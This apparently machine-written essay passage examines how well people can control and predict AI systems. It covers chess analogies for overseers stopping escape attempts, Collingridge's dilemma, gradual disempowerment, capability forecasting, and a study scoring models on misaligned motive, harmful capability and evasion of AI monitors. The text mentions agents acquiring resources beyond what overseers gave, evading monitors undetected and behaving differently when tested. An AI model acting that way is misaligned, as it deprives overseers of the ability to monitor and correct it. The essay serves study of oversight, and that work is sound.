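| 0 | 0.50 | practically none |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.007% |
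| 800 | 0.99 | 37% |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 90% |

A spectator who knows only that one player is rated 800 points higher than the other can predict the result of a game with great confidence, but not the moves. The last column matters more for control. An overseer who must stop every one of an agent's escape attempts is like a player who has to win every game. Even with an 800-point advantage, this overseer would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. An overseer who can recover from a failure is in a much better position.

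The formula assumes that both players start with equal pieces, and a head start can outweigh a large gap in skill. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, played four games against the program Komodo in which he was given small advantages, such as an extra pawn. He drew three and lost one. In 2020 David Smerdon, a lower-rated grandmaster, played six games in which Komodo started without one of its knights, and he won 5–1. Komodo was probably rated more than 800 points above Smerdon, so the formula predicts that he would have scored less than 0.1 points on average in six games from an equal start.

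Smerdon didn't need to predict Komodo's moves to win. A player who is a knight ahead can limit a stronger opponent's chances to use superior skill by exchanging pieces until little is left except the extra knight. But the same advantage may not be enough against other opponents. Programs trained to play without a knight have since beaten grandmasters in fast games.

People who oversee AI systems also start with a material advantage, since they control the electricity, computers and permissions that the systems need. Nobody can calculate how much skill this advantage offsets, because no rating compares an AI system with its overseers across everything either might do. The advantage can also shrink. A chess program can't get extra pieces from outside the game, but an AI system with access to money or other people's computers may be able to acquire resources its overseers didn't give it.

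### What past behaviour reveals

An observer who can't look inside an agent has to predict it from its past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much such an observer can predict. The paper assumes that the agent behaves as if it had a model of cause and effect and chose the decision that model rates best. It also assumes that the model is correct about the effects of the agent's decisions in the circumstances where the agent has been observed. In the basic version, the observer also knows what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent is "weakly predictable" in new circumstances if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all but one.

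The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to help as many patients as possible. Out of every 100 past patients, 40 had a particular blood pressure level. Treatment A cures 20 of these 40, while B cures all 40. Each treatment also cures 20 of the other 60.

The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which brings everyone to the blood pressure that only 40 in 100 had before. The past data show that treatment A cures 20 of those 40 and B cures all of them, but not how the other 60 would respond if a drug brought them to this blood pressure. The AI's model could imply that each treatment would cure any number of those 60, from none to all. A might therefore cure 20 to 80 of the 100 patients, and B 40 to 100. Under the AI's model, B could be better by as many as 80 patients or worse by as many as 40, so the observer can't rule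 out either choice.

Suppose instead that 80 out of every 100 patients already had this blood pressure, and that B cured 70 of them and A cured 30. With the second drug, B would cure at least 70 patients. A would cure at most 50, even if it worked for all of the other 20. The observer can now be sure that the AI will choose B. Prediction becomes possible here when the known difference between the treatments is larger than the number of patients whose response is unknown. Bellot and colleagues prove that prediction is possible exactly when their general version of this condition holds. When it fails, at least two models fit everything the observer has seen but lead to different choices. Observing the agent in several different environments can narrow the range of possibilities further.

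If the AI learns that something about its patients has changed, but neither it nor the observer knows how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much of the AI's past behaviour they have seen. Partial information about the change helps a little. Suppose the AI moves to a hospital where, for unknown reasons, 90% of patients have the blood pressure in question. If the AI learns this figure, the observer can conclude that, under the AI's model, B is at most 55 percentage points worse than A for patients with this blood pressure. Without the figure, the limit would be 100 points. Neither limit is enough to predict the AI's choice.

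Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumption that the observer knows the agent's goal. Suppose the AI pursues its own measure of health, and at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the official measure are also healthy by the AI's. In the example with the second drug, B could then be up to 64 patients worse than A by the AI's measure, instead of 40. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, they again can't rule anything out from past behaviour. They also can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI considers its own decisions fair, because any behaviour is compatible with a model in which the decisions are fair.

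These limits apply only to predictions from past behaviour. Researchers who could read an agent's model directly would have less need to infer it. A hospital can also collect new evidence. It might let the AI recommend treatments for the first hundred patients who take the second drug, while doctors make the decisions. The hospital would then see what the AI chooses for these patients before depending on it, as long as the AI recommends the same treatments under supervision as it would choose on its own.

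## Technologies that become too entrenched to change

A technology becomes entrenched when people invest in it, form habits around it and come to depend on it, which makes it hard to change. For example, a hospital that is still testing an AI's treatment recommendations can decide not to use it. Ten years later, if the hospital has let go the staff who used to choose treatments and rebuilt its records around the AI, giving it up might mean closing wards. People can lose control of a technology in this way even if they understand it well and nothing has gone wrong.

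### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people rarely know about a technology's harmful effects while they are still able to change it. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes a short version of the argument: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

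Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's harms are hard to predict while it is still easy to change, and the technology is hard to control by the time they are clear. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the harm, but change is difficult.

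The dilemma is often weaker in practice. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, a chemist who knows what fuel a new engine burns can work out much of what it will emit. Most successes in environmental and safety regulation in the forty years before the article involved such familiar harms. The rules usually came late but eventually caught up with the technology. That delay is acceptable only if nature can recover from the damage done in the meantime.

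Technologies have been harder to control when scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm, or when the harm depended on how people chose to use the technology. Control is also hard when one name covers many different things, because a rule that applies to all of them restricts too much or too little. The article gives artificial intelligence as an example.

Since early prediction is unreliable, Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He called this property corrigibility. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without predicting how likely and how serious the mistakes will be.

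Suppose a rigid design costs £100 million, plus £200 million to change if it turns out to be a mistake, while a flexible design costs £120 million, plus £20 million to change. The flexible design is cheaper on average if the chance of a mistake is above 11%. As Croy says, the choice depends on a forecast, but the buyer only needs to judge whether the chance is above 11% and doesn't have to foresee what the mistake will be.

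### What makes change expensive

Large investments are the most visible obstacle to changing an entrenched technology. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes how Collingridge studied nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and identified four features that make a technology inflexible: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. If power stations last 40 years and a country replaces them only as they wear out, it replaces 2.5% of them a year, and half of the original stations are still running after 20 years. Closing them all at once would be faster but would waste an average of 20 years' use from each.

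Investing on the basis of a forecast can also make the forecast come true. Collingridge called one version of this the "hedging circle". Energy planners expect demand to grow, so they build more power stations to be safe. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, and the forecast appears to have been right. The planners then have little reason to consider whether efficiency or smaller generators would have been cheaper.

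When other systems depend on a technology, changing it means changing them too. According to Pearson (2016), the economist Brian Arthur found four advantages that an established technology can gain as more people adopt it: larger scale, accumulated learning, adaptation to it, and network effects, which make it more useful to each user as others join.

Network effects can trap people in a technology that all of them would prefer to leave. Suppose 100 firms each use system A or system B. A firm gets 40 points for using A or 60 for using B, plus one point for every firm using the same system, including itself. If all the firms use A, each gets 140 points. They would each get 160 if they all used B, but a firm that switched alone would get only 61. Once more than 40 firms have switched, the rest do better by following. A regulator or trade association that can move 41 firms together can therefore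 control which system the firms use, though no single firm can.

People also lose the skills they would need to return to an older technology. In the 1990s the United States closed the plant that made Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. When it needed more in the 2000s, most of the people who knew how to make it had left and few records remained, so engineers had to rediscover the process. Skills can start to disappear even before a replacement arrives, because fewer students will spend years training for a profession they expect machines to take over.

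Finally, a technology creates groups that benefit from keeping it. These groups can pay for lobbying, and they often employ the experts who know most about the risks. Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. When one expert dominates a field, others may take a long time to notice an error.

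### Does technology steer itself?

These pressures can make a technology seem to set its own course. The political theorist Langdon Winner examined this idea in political thought in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), though he did not think that machines had wills of their own. He used the term "technological drift" to describe how people make many separate decisions for narrow reasons, and the results combine in ways that nobody intended. He used "reverse adaptation" to describe how people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. For example, an electricity company that has built too many power stations may start to promote electric heating. Winner also noted that people had accepted the disruptions of technology as inevitable because nobody asked whether there were alternatives.

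Critics reply that people still make the decisions. *Momentum*, an essay on the concept in technology studies, argues that technology "is not fate but depends on our choices". Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites a metaphor that the historian Alex Roland used for military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People can therefore choose twice, when they invent something and when they adopt it.

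This objection is right about responsibility, since every entrenched technology has owners, customers and regulators who could act differently. But people can make real choices without controlling the result. In the example of the 100 firms, each firm freely chooses to stay with A, and together they get an outcome that none of them prefers. Similarly, a company that stays outside Roland's door may go bankrupt if all its competitors have gone through it.

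One way to judge whether the people in key positions control a technology is to ask what would happen if people with different values replaced them. If the technology would develop differently, the people in those positions do control it. If the replacements would soon make the same decisions or lose their jobs, controlling the technology requires someone who can change the incentives.

### How governments regained control of CFCs

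Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were eventually brought under control, though late. Chemists developed them in 1928 as nontoxic, nonflammable refrigerants, and manufacturers later used them in aerosol cans, foams and cleaning fluids. The danger was not known until 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. *Social Control of Technological Risks* includes this among newly discovered mechanisms of harm, which have been especially hard to regulate.

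| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1978 | The United States bans most aerosol uses of CFCs |
| March 1985 | Countries adopt the Vienna Convention, which sets no limits on CFCs |
| May 1985 | British scientists report a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica |
| September 1987 | Countries adopt the Montreal Protocol, which requires richer members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century |
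| 1990 | Members agree to end CFC production and create a fund to help poorer countries |
| 1996 | Richer countries' deadline for ending production, with limited exceptions |
| 2010 | Poorer countries' deadline |

Several conditions made this possible. Scientists could detect the damage because they had been measuring ozone for decades. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*, a worldwide observing system had existed since 1957, long before anyone suspected CFCs. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments did not have to persuade every owner of a refrigerator. The largest producer, DuPont, had fought regulation, but it endorsed international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Companies could also develop substitutes, so people did not have to give up refrigeration.

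The treaty itself could be corrected. Its first limits were too weak to protect the ozone layer, but expert panels kept reviewing the evidence and members tightened the limits. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so staying out became more expensive as membership grew. The early members changed the incentives for other countries, just as the 41 firms that switch together change them for the remaining firms.

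Regaining control of production did not immediately undo the harm, because one of the most common CFCs stays in the atmosphere for about a century on average. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their levels before the ozone hole. If current policies continue, Antarctic ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066, 79 years after the Montreal Protocol. The long-term trend is better evidence of success than any single year, since WMO (2025) attributes the low ozone loss of 2024 partly to natural variation.

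Control also has to be maintained after a ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Without monitoring, members of the treaty banning CFCs could have unknowingly lost control of emissions again while the treaty remained in force.

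### Gradual disempowerment

People eventually banned CFCs, but AI could replace the people who would make such a decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could become entrenched while weakening people's ability to change course, even if no AI system deceives anyone or seizes power.

Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work in them. This need for workers is easy to overlook because no society has ever done without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reasons to keep them educated, healthy and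 reasonably cooperative.

If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, companies that keep human workers will tend to lose to companies that don't. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. As AI takes over the work, workers lose income and strikes become less effective. A government that gets its revenue from AI profits has less reason to invest in its citizens, and one with automated police has less reason to worry that officers will refuse an order. Elections may continue, but officials increasingly rely on AI to write the laws and explain what they mean.

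The best evidence for this link comes from "rentier states", which are funded largely by revenue such as oil income instead of taxes on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as examples of governments that can become less dependent on their people and therefore less responsive to them. The comparison is imperfect, because even these states need human officials and soldiers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income could prevent poverty but would also make people depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They call this a shifted burden, meaning that people who use one institution to correct another become more vulnerable if the first one fails. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion.

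The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little say over what happens, or absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to absolute disempowerment in which widespread use of AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford to survive.

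Wages might give little warning that humans are losing influence to AI. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI replaces human labour, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers and voters could therefore conclude from years of rising pay that automation was harmless. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking human influence more directly, for example by measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision.

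### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the scenario leaves out conflict. He says it includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. People who expect to lose their jobs can organise, and their expectations may affect events before the technology arrives. Similarly, customers who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. He concludes that the future is likely to branch or reverse, so extending present trends is a poor way to predict it.

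Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance may fail because every institution faces similar pressures. This shows only that resistance can fail. The outcome depends partly on timing. A strike is most powerful while employers still need workers, but few people may have lost enough by then to want one. By the time most people have a reason to strike, employers may no longer need them. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, except that waiting also weakens the people who would have to act. Jedlička's point about expectations matters here because people who foresee the loss can act while they still have leverage.

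Another objection is that institutions respond to people for reasons other than needing their work. Pensioners have considerable political influence in many democracies, and Norway has remained democratic despite its oil wealth. This shows that economic dependence isn't the only source of influence, but neither example tests the scenario, because Norway still needs workers and the officials who count pensioners' votes are human. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is also much weaker if enough essential work continues to require people.

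If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, citizens could protect their interests by asking them to detect a loss of influence and help organise a response. Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning each system with its user is not enough, because every company's AI could faithfully serve that company while competition between companies harmed people in general. This is a good reply to the claim that obedient AI solves the problem automatically, but it doesn't rule out that AI could make cooperation much easier. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

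### "Feral" technology

In *Is AI becoming feral?*, Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez propose the word "feral" for something that was once tame but has escaped control and become worse than wild, like the imported goats that destroyed the vegetation of islands. They claim that trying to control a feral system can make it more dangerous. For instance, a hurried fix to an AI system might move the unwanted behaviour somewhere less visible. They recommend small interventions that people can monitor and reverse.

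The historical examples that Ravetz and colleagues give do little to support their claim that control makes matters worse. Printing helped Martin Luther spread ideas that led to political revolt, which Johannes Gutenberg had not foreseen when he developed his press. But they also describe how the English crown later brought the Bible in English under its authority by commissioning the King James version, so in their own account an attempt at control succeeded. Their other example, the telegraph, supported international finance and its cycles of speculation and collapse. This shows that a technology can destabilise the system around it, but not that trying to control it makes matters worse.

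Control can make matters worse even in a system that physicists understand well, as when someone balancing a stick reacts late and corrects too strongly. Ravetz and colleagues therefore need to show that the danger is greater in feral systems than in ordinary ones.

To test this, researchers would first need a definition of "feral" that doesn't depend on whether control works. If they called a system feral only after control had failed, the claim would be true by definition. They could instead use the word when forecasts of a system's incidents, once accurate, begin to fail repeatedly. This fits Ravetz and colleagues' idea that a feral system has moved outside the class of events its risk analysis was built on.

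Researchers could then set up many isolated groups of AI agents, some whose incidents remained predictable and some whose incidents did not. They would tighten the controls on a random half of each kind and count both the harm that the usual monitoring found and the harm that only a separate audit found. If recorded harm fell while hidden harm rose, the controls would have shifted the harmful behaviour to where the usual monitoring missed it. The claim would gain support if tighter controls increased total harm in the unpredictable groups but not in the predictable ones. If total harm fell in both, the claim would be wrong for systems of this kind.

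Nobody can run such an experiment on a whole society, and simple comparisons between countries would mislead. Governments tend to impose the strictest controls where the problems are worst, so strict controls could appear harmful even if they helped. A fairer comparison would use countries that adopted the same rule at different times for reasons unrelated to how severe their problems were. If a rule can be reversed, a regulator could also suspend it in a few randomly chosen places and see whether harm rises or falls.

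## How well AI capabilities and behaviour are foreseen

Collingridge's dilemma would be less serious for AI if people could foresee what a system will do before they come to depend on it. Developers can predict a large model's average error quite accurately, but not which tasks it will be able to do. Experts have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress. A finished model's behaviour is partly random, and researchers have only begun to test whether they can predict dangerous behaviour.

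### Why average error is easier to predict than abilities

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. Its loss measures its average error, and is higher when the model gave a low probability to the words that actually came next. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as models grow. In a simple version,

loss ∝ N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. If α is 0.08, a figure chosen for illustration, a model ten times as large has a 17% lower loss. Developers fit such a formula to small models and use it to predict the loss of a large one before they pay to train it.

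The loss falls smoothly partly because it averages over many predictions. Suppose a model suddenly learns to multiply, and this helps it predict one word in 10,000. Even if the loss on those words falls from 5 to 0, the average falls by only 0.0005, so nobody looking at the curve would notice the new ability.

Many tasks also require a model to get several steps right in a row. The table is for a hypothetical 20-step problem in which each step has the same independent chance of success.

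| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model that improves steadily at the single steps of a problem scores almost nothing on the whole problem for a long time, and then its score rises sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, in general, a pass-or-fail test makes smooth progress look like a sudden jump.

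### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models' performance is not enough on its own to predict such abilities. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the sudden jumps in ability between smaller and larger models might be illusory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the jumps appeared under all-or-nothing measures, while the probability that models assigned to the right answer rose smoothly.

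A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains only some of the reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that whether a model gains a capability depends partly on chance. Training starts from random parameter values and presents the data in a random order. The researchers taught small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, repeated the training hundreds of times with different random choices, and tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups also appeared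 when performance was measured on a continuous scale, so the pass-or-fail test had not created them.

Suppose training succeeds 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time at five increasing model sizes. A company that trains one model of each size might see three failures and then two successes. This looks like a threshold, but with different luck the apparent threshold would have been at another size. Zhao and colleagues did find a size below which no model learned the method, but it was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

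*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten training runs of language models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, to study when abilities appear. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at different points in different runs. It appeared earlier on average in larger models, and some of the smaller ones never acquired it. A model gained the ability when it learned which earlier words to use for its prediction. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the ability appeared, that version gained most of the ability.

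Internal changes of this kind can give early warning of a new ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports an experiment on 30 small models in which one internal component formed before a related ability appeared, by a median of 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run. In all 15 test runs, the ability appeared within the 300-step window forecast from this component. The method requires researchers to know in advance which component to watch, and the paper does not claim that it works on the largest models.

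A developer who cannot predict when an ability will appear can still test for it repeatedly during training. This works only for abilities that somebody thinks to test, and the tests must be frequent. Most of the saved models that Baherwani and colleagues studied were 1,000 training steps apart, and the ability could go from absent to present between one saved model and the next.

### Forecasting a large model from small ones

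Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, performance jumped, fluctuated, got worse as models improved, or had no clear trend. The trend also depended on how a test was set up. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which offered more answer choices and differed in some other ways.

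*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found a more orderly relationship, with results from all its model sizes and training methods falling on a single curve when plotted against the loss. Part of the disagreement may come from what the two papers measured. The later one averages accuracy over five tasks, which can hide irregularities in any one of them. On tasks where small models score close to zero, it measures the probability a model gives to the correct answer rather than whether the model would produce that answer.

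van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to learn something from models that fail a test completely. They gave the models hints, for instance by revealing part of a worked solution, and varied the size of the hint. Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints grew, and a bigger hint had much the same effect as a bigger model. Suppose that revealing half the solution helps as much as a thousandfold increase in computing power. A small model's score with the hint then indicates how a model trained with a thousand times the computing power would score without it.

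In their most precise test, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted how well a model would do on school mathematics problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. A stronger model that had seen the solutions gave these smaller models hints by influencing their choice of words. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%, while ordinary extrapolation was off by 13 points. Across several families of models and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. These forecasts were for models that already existed, so the method hasn't yet been shown to work for models that nobody has trained. It also needs a test with known solutions, so it can't reveal an ability that no one has thought of.

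A forecast based on computing power can go out of date when developers find better training methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the accuracy that developers could attain with a given amount of computing power. Estimates from earlier models held up well for later ones on four of six tests. In mathematical reasoning, however, the accuracy attainable with the same computing power kept rising.

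The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. The newer results fit this description. Developers can forecast scores on many existing tests, but they could still fail to predict a dangerous ability that appears in an unexpected form.

### Forecasts of progress

Forecasting what AI will be able to do by a certain date is harder, because it also requires predicting how much companies will spend and what they will invent. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts forecast that AI would score 14% on a hard coding benchmark, and it scored 33%. The two figures may not refer to the same set of problems, and easier problems could raise the score without any improvement in the models. The institute still thinks recent results show that the median expert is substantially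 underestimating progress.

Scores also rose very quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September. In March a forecaster could extrapolate only from scores near zero, which is the problem that hints are meant to solve.

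Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with different supporting software, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. A forecast of Astra's score could therefore have been wrong by 37 percentage points even if the forecaster had judged the model perfectly. The foundation considers the lower score the fair one for comparing models because every company's model can use the same software.

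Other forecasts have been too optimistic. Users of Metaculus, a website that combines their forecasts, predict when a "weakly general" AI will exist, meaning a single system that can pass several specified tests, including a conversation test and a video game. In 2023 they expected one in about 2026, but by July 2026 their forecast had moved to August 2028. The delay may be partly because AI companies have little reason to build one system that passes this particular combination of tests. A model can therefore do much better than expected on difficult coding problems while the forecast date for general ability moves later.

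### When models outgrow the test

Forecasters also need reliable measurements of what models can do now. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed 50% of the time, by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, its time horizon lies beyond nearly all the data, and small differences in the results can change the estimate a lot.

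Suppose a model completes 80% of the tasks that take people 4 hours, and METR also has 20 tasks that take 12 hours. The table shows the time horizon that a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve gives for three possible results.

| 12-hour tasks completed | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 19 hours |
| 13 of 20 | 29 hours |
| 14 of 20 | 67 hours |

Two extra successes more than triple the estimated time horizon. METR therefore calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and estimated only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The estimates also depend on how METR fits the curve. A correction to the fitting in March 2026 lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20%.

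This is a problem for control as well as for forecasting. If a law imposed safety requirements on any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, regulators could not reliably tell when a model had reached that level. They would need longer tasks, which cost more to create because skilled people have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

### How much behaviour varies from run to run

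Language models usually choose each word at random, using probabilities they have calculated, so the same question can get different answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' mistakes are. They divided errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one run to the next. A model that always chooses the same wrong answer has only bias. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence". They generally ran each question at least 30 times on models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini.

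Hägele and colleagues found that the longer the models reasoned or acted, the more inconsistent their failures were. The difficulty of the questions does not fully explain this, because even among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were more inconsistent, though about equally accurate. In one family of models, larger ones failed more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

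Higher error-incoherence does not necessarily make a model less predictable. Suppose a small model's error consists of 60 units of squared bias and 40 of variance, while a larger model's consists of 5 units of squared bias and 15 of variance. Variance makes up 40% of the small model's error and 75% of the larger model's, but the larger model has less bias and less variance.

Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail more often through something like industrial accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. Their main tests used tasks with clear correct answers, where they believed the training objective matched what people wanted. They warn that bias, meaning consistent error, could dominate where the training objective is wrong, so their results are weak evidence about hidden goals.

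Inconsistent errors are easier to reduce in some settings. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 32 of them removed about 97% of it, but the bias stayed the same. Averaging is also little use for actions that nobody can undo. If an agent permanently deletes a company's records on its first attempt, correct behaviour on later attempts won't restore them.

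### Variation is not necessarily chaos

None of these studies shows that AI models are chaotic in the technical sense. Hägele and colleagues describe language models as dynamical systems, whose state changes step by step, but their experiments measure how much answers differ, not how fast nearby states move apart. Chaos occurs in systems without randomness, whereas two runs of a language model can differ simply because the random choices were different.

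Their experiments also don't isolate sensitivity to small changes in input. On two of the tests, each run had a different set of examples before the question, so the results combine the effects of the examples and of random word choice. Even a large response to a small change in wording isn't necessarily chaos. For example, if "don't" is added to an instruction to delete a file, a good model should keep the file.

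Researchers could test a model for chaos by switching off its random choice of words, starting it from two almost identical internal states and estimating the Lyapunov exponent from how the gap between them changes.

Random variation limits prediction even without chaos. Xu and colleagues define a system's predictability as the highest accuracy a forecast of it can reach. If a model randomly answers "yes" in 70% of runs, the best possible forecast of its next answer is right 70% of the time. Testers can still estimate this rate by running the model repeatedly, which is enough for planning around common failures.

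Rare failures are harder to foresee. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it. If people then use the model a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Anyone who knew the failure rate could predict this number quite well, but the developer might learn the rate only after release.

### A score for the risk of losing control

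Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to predict dangerous behaviour before it happens. They used 29 tests to rate models on three factors: misaligned motive (M), such as seeking power; harm-enabling capability (C), such as skill at cyberattacks; and monitoring evasion (E), the ability to avoid detection or interfere with oversight. Each rating runs from 0 to 1, and the overall score is

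M × C × E

Multiplying the ratings reflects the idea that loss of control requires all three factors, so the score is zero if any rating is zero. One model's rating for misaligned motive rose from 0.29 to 0.39 when it reasoned before answering, which by itself would raise its overall score by about a third.

Huang and colleagues scored 13 models and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in 400 simulated cases, made up of 20 scenarios with 20 variations each. A case counted as a failure if the model carried out a specified harmful act and the monitor, another AI model (GPT-4.1), did not detect it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. When they compared scores and failure rates for each model in each scenario, it was 0.57.

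Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. By this measure, the score accounts for about 71% of the variation in average failure rates between models, but only 32% of the variation across models and scenarios. It is better at ranking models than at predicting where a particular model will fail, which people need to know when deciding how to use that model.

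Thirteen models are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.84. That interval is too narrow if related models behave alike, and five of the 13 are from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Huang and colleagues built the scenarios in a way that makes a correlation more likely. Each scenario combines one aspect of each factor, such as power-seeking, autonomy and sabotage, and its score uses the same three aspects. Some of the sabotage tests measure how often a model completes a risky task without a monitor catching it, which is very close to the definition of failure. The result shows that short tests of certain tendencies help predict the same tendencies in longer tasks, but not that these are the tendencies that would cause a real loss of control.

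Some of the ratings are questionable too. One test of misaligned motive counts how often a model asks a user to clarify an ambiguous request. Huang and colleagues treat this as a sign of curiosity, which they define as exploring beyond the assigned task, but most users would consider asking for clarification good behaviour.

The simulations also encouraged some models to misbehave. In one case, the instructions told the model to keep an unauthorised copy of malicious code, so a failure there may reflect instruction-following more than the model's own motives. GPT-4.1 was both the monitor and the judge of whether harm had occurred, so the judge could have missed the same harms as the monitor. This is less likely because the judge had the full record of the model's actions and could investigate the simulated computer. A better monitor might have caught many of the failures.

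The score helped somewhat to reduce risk. One Qwen model did the harmful act undetected in 32% of cases. Training it against the three motives on which it scored worst reduced this to 25%. Training it against all five motives worked equally well but did more damage to its general abilities, so using the score to choose the motives limited the damage without lowering the failure rate further. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect reduced the original model's failure rate only to 30%. The two measures together reduced it to 22%.

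Researchers could test the score more rigorously by having people who don't know how it works write the scenarios, and by publishing new models' scores before anyone runs them. They could also check whether the full score predicts failures better than a single factor. They would still need evidence from real incidents, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The 13 models averaged 0.71 on tests of whether they could recognise their situation, including whether they were being monitored.

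## Losing and regaining control of AI agents in 2026

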